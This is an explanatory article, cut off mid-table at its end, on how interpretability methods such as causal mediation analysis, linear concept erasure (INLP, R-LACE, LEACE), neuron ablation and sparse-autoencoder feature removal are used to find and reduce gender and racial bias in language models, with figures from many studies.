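# Using interpretability to locate and remove social bias inside language models

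## What counts as social bias in a model, and how to trace it to components

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from very large amounts of human writing, and it picks up the social regularities of that writing along with grammar and facts. A model completing "The nurse said that" may give "she" several times the probability of "he", and a model scoring résumés may rank two differently when only the names differ. Developers can respond by retraining the model, fine-tuning it (a shorter round of further training) or adding instructions to the prompt. They can also try to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, to find the parts of the model that produce the bias and change only those. The call for papers of the Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference, listed "biases" among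 the problems to which researchers should apply interpretability and asked for comparisons with fine-tuning and prompting.

### Three targets for an edit

Researchers use "bias" for several things, and an edit aimed at one can damage another. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, distinguish them by whether demographic information is causally relevant to the task.

A model sometimes needs to use gender, race or another demographic attribute to answer correctly. For example, it should expect "he" after "The king laughed because", and it should be able to name the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. This ability to identify an attribute where it matters is called demographic recognition. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) contrasts the king sentence with "The salesperson laughed because". Nothing in the second sentence indicates the person's gender,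 so a strong preference for "he" is a stereotyped association. Shan and Mueller use this contrast to define a good edit, which should remove all influence of a demographic signal on tasks like the salesperson sentence while preserving its influence on tasks like the king sentence.

An outcome gap is a difference in a model's decisions between inputs that differ only in a demographic signal. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, for this gap. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced every gendered word with "patient", and inserted a "male" or "female" signal directly into the model's internal state. They then asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The gap is the average difference between the yes-or-no answers under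 the two signals. One sample answer under the female signal listed the patient's anxiety and eviction as grounds for concern, while one under the male signal reported no direct indication of risk.

These targets are harder to separate than the examples suggest, because some associations are partly true. About 76% of people with multiple sclerosis in the United States are women. When Ahsan and colleagues had OLMo write short case descriptions of patients with the disease, 94% of the patients were female. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 64% in the population and 98% in the model's output. Editing the model to produce an even split would also misrepresent who has these diseases. Anyone planning an edit therefore has to determine the correct value first, and for many tasks it is not parity.

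Studies of social bias in language models often use two tests of stereotyped association. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains 16,995 items, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless option. For example, "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" can be completed with "soft", "determined" or "fish". An unbiased model would assign the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one exactly half the time. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions on nine categories such as age, religion and disability. Some questions come with a context that leaves the answer open, so that "unknown" is correct, and others with a context that settles it. Parrish and colleagues scored the answer a model picks because a bias in its internal representations does not guarantee a biased output.

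### Activations, neurons, heads and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. Here, a neuron means a single coordinate in such a list. Each token starts with a fixed list that the model has learned for it, called its embedding. The text then passes through a stack of layers.

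Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to one, then brings across a mixture of their information in those proportions. The MLP then transforms each token's activations separately. Both add their results to a running total for the token, called the residual stream. Later layers read from that total, and its final state determines the probabilities for the next word. Gender information in "nurse" might therefore enter with the embedding and gain strength in an MLP, and an attention head might then carry it to the position where the model chooses a pronoun. Someone editing the model to remove bias wants to know which of these steps matters.

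For some years, the usual tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as gender, from a model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued much of what activations contain. But Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the probe and the model are separate systems. A probe that recovers gender from the activations at "nurse" shows that the information is there, but the model may never use it when it picks a pronoun.

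Experiments reviewed in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that probes often succeed even when researchers attach meaningless labels to words, and that they can recover linguistic properties the model's task never required. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming them by intervening on the model. *It's How You Ask* (2026) follows that order in studying prompts that differ in gender-associated features of language. Probes recovered the feature best at layer 5. The researchers then swapped activations between paired prompts, one layer at a time, and the largest shifts in output came from layers 0 to 7. The swapping experiment was needed to establish that the probes had pointed to the right region in this case.

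### Causal mediation analysis

The theory behind swapping activations to measure their influence comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method. In a standard example, a drug causes headaches, and patients who get them take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the patient's health both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The input text takes the place of the drug, a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin, and the model's choice of pronoun is the health outcome. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence with and without a change to any internal value, whereas doctors can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

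The method starts from a measure of bias. For a prompt u, Vig and colleagues define

y(u) = p(anti-stereotypical word | u) / p(stereotypical word | u)

The measure y(u) is the probability a model gives the anti-stereotypical word divided by the probability it gives the stereotypical word. A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 means the model leans towards the stereotype. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the anti-stereotypical word is "he" and the stereotypical word is "she". GPT-2, the model family used in the main experiments, gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y(u) is about 0.14.

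Next comes an intervention on the text, which they call set-gender. It replaces the profession with a word whose gender is a matter of definition and runs against the stereotype: "nurse" becomes "man", "doctor" becomes "woman". For "The man said that", the model gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect (TE) is the proportional change:

TE = y(after set-gender) / y(original) − 1

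With the rounded ratios, this is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To find out how much of this change passes through one component, the researcher mixes the two runs. For the natural indirect effect (NIE), the text stays "The nurse said that", and the chosen component alone takes the value it had when the model processed "The man said that":

NIE = y(original text, component at its set-gender value) / y(original) − 1

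The natural direct effect (NDE) reverses the arrangement. The text changes to "man" while the component keeps the value it had for "nurse":

NDE = y(set-gender text, component at its original value) / y(original) − 1

Averaging each quantity over many prompts gives a score for the component. A large indirect effect means that changing this component alone greatly shifts the model's pronoun predictions.

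To study neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. For attention heads, they used Winobias and Winogender, two existing sets of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. For the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they compared the model's probabilities for "was caring", which makes "she" the nurse, and "was screaming", which makes her the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he", and the mediator is the head's pattern of attention weights from the pronoun back to the rest of the sentence. The researchers tested five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and ran smaller checks on other models of the period. These models are long superseded, so the specific locations they found are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure is still in use.

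The effect came from training. On the profession prompts, GPT-2 small had an average total effect of 112, compared with 0.12 for the same network with random weights. On Winobias, changing 10 attention heads selected by a search had as much effect as changing all 144 together. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. One of the most influential heads attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, and another attended from the pronoun to the anti-stereotypical one.

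The figure of 10 heads has two caveats. First, the 10 heads match only the net effect of all the heads, and many of the others reduce that effect. Second, the researchers dropped sentences with a negative total effect, then the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 Winobias examples and roughly doubled the average total effect, from 0.115 to 0.249.

About 4% of neurons were enough to reproduce the full effect in GPT-2 small, and 57% of those were in the embeddings and the first layer. These early parts of the network score high partly because the set-gender intervention changes an input word. Overwriting all the embedding values of "nurse" with those of "man" is equivalent to typing "man" instead. The pattern was also less general than the one for heads, because the effect fell more sharply after the embeddings in GPT-2 than in any of the five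 other models tested. For models such as BERT, which fill in blanks instead of predicting the next word, the results for heads depended on how the researchers scored answers of several words.

Changing all the neurons in GPT-2 small at once also had an indirect effect of 112.3, while their individual effects added up to only 4.0. A list of the highest-scoring individual components can therefore be a poor guide to the set that matters. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searches for whole sets instead, using causal tracing, also known as activation patching. The method gives each component a setting between its original value and its value under the altered text, adjusts all the settings together to maximise the change in bias, and gradually forces each one to either end of its range. In Llama-3.2-1B on WinoBias, the best tenth of the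 heads found this way scored 0.752, against 0.279 for the heads with the highest individual scores. In Qwen3-1.7B the two methods nearly tied, at 0.090 and 0.089. How much worse it is to rank components individually seems to depend on the model, and is hard to know without trying both methods.

### From locating a bias to removing it

Vig and colleagues proposed mediation analysis as a guide to where one might intervene, but the indirect effect was not designed to separate a stereotype from legitimate knowledge of gender. A high indirect effect alone therefore does not show that a component is biased or should be removed.

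A model with no stereotype about nurses could still show a large total effect. Its y(u) for "The nurse said that" would be exactly 1, but replacing "nurse" with "man" should still raise "he", because "man" is male by definition. If the ratio rose to 13.1 as before, the total effect would be 12.1. In the real example, more than half of the distance from 0.14 to 13.1 on a logarithmic scale lies above 1 and so comes from reading "man" correctly. A component that carries this legitimate information will score high whether or not it also carries the stereotype. The comparison with random weights does not separate the two, because the model learns both in training.

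Ahsan and colleagues give direct evidence that the same site can carry factual gender information and influence which pronouns a model gives to people in different professions. They ran OLMo on a prompt about prostate cancer and recorded the output of the layer 18 MLP at the word "prostate", where the male gender information is factual. They then scaled this activation up five times and inserted it into profession sentences from Vig's dataset that the model had completed with a female pronoun. The pronoun became male in 25 of 26 sentences, including one about a nurse. Removing gender information at this site could plausibly also weaken the model's knowledge of who gets prostate cancer.

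Because the signal was scaled up, the experiment shows that layer 18 responds to a strong gender signal, but not that the stereotype about nurses normally passes through it. In the same team's experiments with patient descriptions, the inserted signal had no effect at its natural strength and worked only when at least doubled. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a mediation study of gender bias in models that take images as well as text, similarly cautions that its experiments measure how the output changes when researchers replace activations, and do not identify natural causal pathways. Other attributes may be less localized than gender. For race, Ahsan and colleagues found relevant activations in both early and middle layers, and changing several neighbouring layers at once worked better than changing one.

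Even a correctly identified site may be the wrong place to edit. The best-known evidence comes from work on facts, not bias. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then tried to overwrite each fact at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.98 between tracing scores and editing success across the layers of one model, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream. The researchers chose their editing site by measuring edits directly. For someone removing a bias, a tracing result is best used as a shortlist of places to try.

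An edit that reduces gender stereotyping can also weaken a model's use of factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured this effect using human ratings of how strongly each word is linked to a gender by stereotype, as with "salesperson", and by definition, as with "king". They estimated how much each rating influenced a model's preference between "he" and "she". They then applied DAMA, an earlier method that alters the weights of MLPs in the middle and upper layers to break the link between professions and gendered words. In Llama 2 7B, the influence of stereotype fell 38%, from 0.234 to 0.144, and the influence of factual gender fell almost as much, by 34%, from 0.311 to 0.205.

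The two signals differ, though. In a layer of the larger Llama 2 13B, the same team found that factual gender was strongly related to relatively few dimensions of the activations, while the stereotype was weakly related to many. They built a second method that spares the dimensions where factual gender dominates. In each edited layer, it removed about 99% of the statistical association (covariance) with the stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of the association with factual gender.

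## Erasing a demographic attribute from a model's representations

The second method of Limisiewicz and colleagues is an example of concept erasure. A researcher usually collects activations from a chosen layer and labels each one with the attribute to remove, such as the gender of the person a text describes. The researcher then computes a transformation of the activations that prevents a given class of predictors from recovering the label. This does not require first identifying a responsible neuron or attention head.

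The labels determine what disappears. An eraser fitted to gender labels removes factual gender along with the stereotype, so it can damage demographic recognition.

The goal of most erasers is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess. A linear predictor multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

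Researchers first tried erasure on word embeddings. They chose a gender direction by hand, typically the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", and removed each neutral word's component along it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this mostly hid the bias. Words that had leaned male before the edit still clustered together afterwards, as did words that had leaned female, and a classifier could recover the old grouping.

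### Repeated projection: INLP

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender. The classifier's weights form a vector w, and the method subtracts from every activation x its component along w:

x → x − w (w·x) / (w·w)

This projects x onto the nullspace of w, the set of vectors for which the classifier's weighted sum is zero. That classifier can no longer detect gender, but another one may still find it in the remaining dimensions. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the projected activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new classifier's accuracy falls to chance.

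On GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, a linear classifier could at first separate male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. After 35 rounds of removing learned directions, its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing just ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "mother" minus "father", left it at 80.7%. The method only partly reduced the problem that Gonen and Goldberg had raised. The correlation between a profession's original gender lean and the share of its neighbours with that lean fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

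The same team also tested INLP on 393,423 online biographies, using a classifier that predicts a person's profession from activations of the language model BERT. They measured bias with the true-positive-rate gap, which for surgeons is the difference between the share of female surgeons and the share of male surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. INLP reduced the root-mean-square gap across 28 professions from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

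A classifier may fail to predict gender from activations across the whole data set but still predict it within one profession, such as nursing. For this test, the researchers therefore changed the procedure and trained the gender classifier in each round on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

### When one direction is enough

INLP used 300 rounds on the BERT activations, and each round removes a dimension that may also carry useful information. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) asked whether so many rounds were necessary. Their method, R-LACE, alternates between fitting the best linear gender classifier and adjusting the projection to make that classifier's predictions as poor as possible.

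On the biographies, removing one direction with R-LACE cut the accuracy of linear gender prediction from 99.3% to 52.5%, about chance, and barely changed profession accuracy, which went from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP needed about 100 directions to bring gender prediction down to about chance, and it lowered profession accuracy to 71.9%. The true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.145 to 0.109 with R-LACE and to 0.099 with INLP.

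However, hiding gender from linear classifiers did not always reduce the gap. In a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, R-LACE cut gender prediction accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap only fell from 0.123 to 0.117, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

The direction can also be simple to compute. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out the difference between the average male and average female vectors. This single step hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

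### Equal averages and the smallest edit: LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that activations are linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same mean activation. Equivalently, no coordinate of the activations covaries with the group label.

If all groups have the same mean representation, no linear predictor of the attribute can beat a constant guess. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean, so equal means give every group the same average output. Under the usual (convex) ways of scoring predictions, always guessing that average scores at least as well, on average, as giving outputs that vary within a group. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear predictor can use the difference to beat a constant guess.

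Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance, among all affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. W whitens the data, meaning that it rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For two groups whose means differ by a vector δ, and activations with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

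r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from the earlier methods. Suppose two equally common groups have means (1,0) and (−1,0), and the total covariance is [[2,1],[1,2]]. The groups differ on average only in the first coordinate, but the two coordinates are correlated.

| Edit | (3,4) becomes | Group means afterwards | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
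| Orthogonal projection along the mean difference | (0,4) | both (0,0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (2,4) | both (0,0) | 1.5 |
| INLP, one round | (2.2,4.4) | (0.2,0.4) and (−0.2,−0.4) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0,0) | both (0,0) | 4 |

Orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces it with the best linear guess from the second coordinate, which is half the second coordinate because the covariance is 1 and the second coordinate's variance is 2. The second coordinate has the same mean in both groups, so a linear predictor can't use the guess to tell the groups apart, and the guess preserves some of what the first coordinate contained. Guardedness only requires the mean difference to be zero, so LEACE can choose the subspace where the points land, whereas orthogonal projection finds the nearest point in a given subspace.

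INLP with a least-squares classifier does worse here. The classifier's weights point along (2,−1), because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels variation that the two coordinates share. Projecting out (2,−1) leaves the group means slightly apart, so INLP needs a second round, which removes the only remaining dimension.

The same issue arises with steering, where engineers often subtract an activation's component along a concept direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this subtraction matches LEACE when the activations have zero mean and unit variance in every direction. Other activations, like those in the example, can need a different edit.

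On the BERT biographies, LEACE cut the true-positive-rate gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues then refitted the profession classifier on the erased activations. Accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. Anyone who retrains a classifier after erasure therefore needs to measure the bias again.

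### What nonlinear classifiers can recover

Two groups can have equal means and still be distinguishable. If one group's values are half −1 and half 1 and the other's are all 0, both average 0. No linear predictor can then do better than a constant guess, but a classifier that uses distance from zero separates the groups perfectly.

Real activations contain differences of this kind. After INLP had reduced linear gender prediction on GloVe to chance, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. After R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) compared LEACE with three methods designed to stop nonlinear classifiers, the earlier FaRM and KRaM and their own LEOPARD. LEOPARD looks for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match. The version in the table below applies a form of LEACE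 first. "Neighbours kept" is the average overlap between the nearer half of a word's neighbours before and after the edit.

| Eraser | Gender recovered, GloVe | Neighbours kept, GloVe | Gender recovered, biographies | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 0.94 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.67 | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.62 | 56.4% | 51.4% |
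| LEOPARD | 51.8% | 0.76 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 0.50 | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEACE preserved almost all the information in the representations, including gender. The nonlinear methods brought gender recovery close to chance, but on the biographies they lowered profession accuracy by 14 to 29 percentage points. The loss in accuracy depends on the task. When Saillenfest and Lemberger erased race, as indicated by dialect, from representations of tweets, FaRM and KRaM reduced its recovery from 88.0% to 53.7% and lowered the accuracy of sentiment prediction only from 75.8% to 73.9%.

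These figures were measured with particular classifiers, and a stronger one might recover more. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) and offers a guarantee under stated conditions on the population. It reports better trade-offs than earlier methods.

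### Classifiers with several classes

Linear guardedness can also fail when the only thing added after the erasure is a log-linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum for each class and turns the sums into probabilities. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved that the predictions of a two-class log-linear classifier cannot reveal a guarded two-valued attribute, under a simplifying assumption about the classifier's probabilities, but the predictions of a classifier with more classes can reveal it.

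Suppose activations lie in a plane, with women in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants and men in the other two, in equal numbers. Both groups average to the centre, so gender is linearly guarded. A classifier with four classes can still assign one class to each quadrant, because it picks the largest of four weighted sums, and that step is not linear even though each sum is. Anyone who sees the predicted class can then tell the person's gender.

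After R-LACE was applied to BERT's representations of biographies, classifiers with four to eight classes still recovered almost all the gender information. These classifiers were trained specifically to leak gender, so the result is a worst case. Ordinary two-class profession classifiers leaked little of it.

The result matters for language models because their final layer is a log-linear classifier with thousands of classes, one for each token. Some earlier work had assumed that, because this layer is linear, erasing gender just before it would keep gender out of the predictions. The proof for two classes does not extend to a classifier with thousands.

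### When the attribute and the task are associated

Linear guardedness, as defined so far, is a property of the whole population. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a binary task label and a binary attribute are associated, activations can be linearly guarded both overall and within each task class only if they lose all linear information about the task.

The researchers' experiments use images and concern privacy, but the proof applies to any vectors. Take 100 nurses, of whom 90 are women, and 100 surgeons, of whom 10 are women. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender. The women then average 0.9 and the men 0.1, simply because more of the women are nurses. Guardedness over the whole population forbids that difference. If the score is to keep separating the professions by one point within each gender, it has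 to shift women down by 0.8 relative to men in the same profession:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Men | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Women and men now have the same average score overall, but their scores differ within the same profession, which they did not before. A female nurse and a male surgeon, the two most common kinds of person in the data, now get nearly the same score. An edit meant to remove bias can therefore both create an outcome gap and reduce accuracy. This conflict may also help explain why the gap rose again when Belrose and colleagues refitted their profession classifier, although they did not test that.

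He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, which equalises the group means within each task class without changing the association between the task and the attribute. In the example, it would leave the original score unchanged. It needs both profession and gender labels during fitting, but neither at inference. The 2020 version of INLP for biographies had a similar aim, since it trained each gender classifier within one profession.

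In the main experiment, the task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, whereas TC-LEACE reduced it only to 0.865. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Neither method hid the tube well from the stronger of a linear and a nonlinear classifier. Among patients with the same diagnosis, that classifier's AUROC for detecting the tube fell from 0.870 to 0.771 after LEACE and to 0.767 after TC-LEACE.

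The benefit of TC-LEACE depends on a strong association between the attributes. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated, its advantage did not pass the statistical test that the researchers had set in advance. So the choice between the two methods may matter little for professions with a balanced workforce.

An alternative is to preserve the task information explicitly. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds to LEACE the condition that the covariance between activations and the task label stay the same. He and colleagues showed that this does not avoid the conflict, because the edited activations are still guarded over the whole population. In their X-ray tests, the results for retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between this method and LEACE.

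The right guarantee therefore depends on the purpose of the erasure. If a profession classifier should treat women and men in the same job alike, guardedness within each profession is the closer match. Preventing any linear predictor from inferring gender from the activations requires guardedness across the whole population, which may make profession predictions less accurate.

### Whether linear erasure changes what a model does

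As with any probe, the model may not use the gender information that a new nonlinear classifier can recover. Belrose and colleagues point to research suggesting that networks encode many features linearly. If later layers also read gender linearly, removing the linear part could still change the model's behaviour.

Their test supports this for grammar. They removed linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69. Saillenfest and Lemberger's results on tweets also partly support the reply. After LEACE, a nonlinear classifier could still identify race 84.5% of the time, but the difference between the two groups' sentiment predictions fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The nonlinear erasers FaRM and KRaM reduced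 the difference further, to 0.06 and 0.04, so the information LEACE left behind still affected predictions.

A deep model can also turn nonlinear information back into linear information. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from the residual stream. The edit had a larger effect than a control edit, but after a single attention sub-layer, linear predictors could recover the measure nearly as well as without the erasure.

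Belrose and colleagues address this problem with concept scrubbing, which they used on LLaMA. It fits an eraser at the first layer, runs the edited activations through the next layer, fits another eraser to the result, and continues to the last layer. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model could leave some of the concept behind, because each edit changes what later layers receive. INLP is unsuitable for scrubbing because it removes so many dimensions that applying it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish. Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing only on parts of speech, and called for experiments on much narrower concepts to check whether the model's behaviour changes as intended.

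## Switching off neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Ablation targets individual units, such as single neurons, and usually sets them to zero, whereas concept erasure removes a direction that usually spans many coordinates of the activations. A model has too many units to test one by one, so researchers rank them with a score, and the choice of score largely determines what the edit does.

### Scoring units with integrated gradients

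The indirect effect of a unit is the most direct score, but measuring it takes a separate run of the model for every unit. Gradients take less compute, because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients of all units. A gradient is the rate at which an output, such as the score for "she", changes when a unit's activation changes slightly.

Ablation can change a unit's activation by a large amount, so the gradient, which measures the effect of a slight change, can miss its effect. Suppose the score for "she" rises by the same amount as a unit's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. At an activation of 4, the gradient is zero, but setting the activation to zero would still lower the score by 1.

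Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along the whole path from zero to the actual activation:

IG(h) = h × ∫₀¹ F′(αh) dα

Here h is the unit's activation, F is the output as a function of that activation, and α moves from 0 to 1. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.25. Multiplying by 4 gives 1, the true effect. Researchers replace the integral with a sum over a few steps. They often scale many units together to save time, which makes each unit's score only approximate.

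### Ablating neurons

In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to look for the neurons behind particular stereotypes in four versions of BERT. They took 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences, and used GPT-4o mini to write ten fill-in-the-blank prompts for each. For example, the stereotyped answer to "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic" is "young people". On average, the method selected only 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per stereotype.

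The researchers then set the neurons selected for each category of bias to zero and measured perplexity. For a single blank, perplexity is one divided by the probability of the expected word, so it rises as the model becomes less confident in the stereotyped answer. In the cased version of BERT-base, their index of the increase was 1.93 on prompts from the targeted category and 1.30 on control prompts. In the uncased version, the figures were much closer, at 2.34 and 2.03. The control prompts were stereotypes from other categories, so these results do not measure the effect on ordinary language.

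Higher perplexity on a stereotyped answer doesn't necessarily mean the model is fairer. Suppose the probability of "young" in the blank falls from 0.4 to 0.2, while that of "old" falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Perplexity on the stereotyped answer doubles, from 2.5 to 5, but "young" is still four times as likely as "old". The lost probability could also go to another stereotyped group or to a meaningless word. A test of fairness has to compare the stereotyped answer with an alternative, as StereoSet does.

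D'Souza (2026) made that comparison in a UC Davis thesis, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, and found almost no effect. D'Souza trained a probe on the outputs of attention heads to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences. It reached about 73% accuracy on GPT-2 Small and 80% on Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza then ranked neurons by their average contribution to the probe's accuracy. Removing about 5% of them reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

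Zeroing the high-ranking neurons inside the models barely changed their output. The share of StereoSet items on which the model preferred the stereotype (50% is neutral) went from 56.0% to 55.9% in GPT-2 and from 58.2% to 57.7% in Llama. D'Souza attributes this to the same information reaching the output by other routes. A classifier reached 73% accuracy using GPT-2's word embeddings alone, and the residual stream carries those embeddings past any ablated head. The ranking also reflected each neuron's usefulness to the probe, not its effect on the model's output.

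Editing neurons can reduce bias when researchers choose the neurons by their effect on the output. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to the final activations that a model turns into word probabilities. One of their two scores measures how much a neuron contributes to differences in the model's predictions between demographic groups. They held the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices on WinoBias fell from 25.3 percentage points to 1.0. On BBQ, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 74.5% on questions whose context leaves the answer open, and fell from 91.2% to 89.0% on questions whose context settles it.

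Editing this late may also help because no later layer can restore the signal. The gap alone is not enough to judge an edit. In the same experiments, an older neuron-ablation method cut the WinoBias gap in Llama 3.2 3B from 91.4 points to 0.25, but the edited model then chose neither pronoun 13.4% of the time, which it had never done before.

### What a sparse autoencoder adds

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so ablating it can damage behaviour that has nothing to do with bias. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation x as

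x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction the SAE has learned, called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training penalises a large ε, and it also penalises large values of f so that only a few features are active on any input. Ablating feature i means setting fᵢ to zero, which subtracts fᵢvᵢ from the activation.

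In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the model's activations had dimensions. Crowdworkers rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons. On a test of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

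The decomposition is imperfect, and in that study the reconstruction error ε held 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that an edit should add ε back, because otherwise the measured effect combines the ablation with damage from the SAE's own errors. They also warn that a concept can be split across several features, or that a specialised feature can take over part of a broader one. An inactive "gender" feature therefore does not show that gender information is absent.

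### SHIFT: removing features by hand

Marks and colleagues used SAE features to correct a biased classifier with a method called SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, it identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

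SHIFT first uses integrated gradients to find the features that most influence the classifier. A person then inspects these features and decides which are irrelevant to the task. The researchers ablate the irrelevant features, of which there were 55 here, and can then retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies. The method does not need data in which gender doesn't predict profession, and the person does not have to know in advance that gender is the problem.

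The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* tested a much simpler alternative, which was to delete pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and train an ordinary classifier on the remaining text.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group | Match with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
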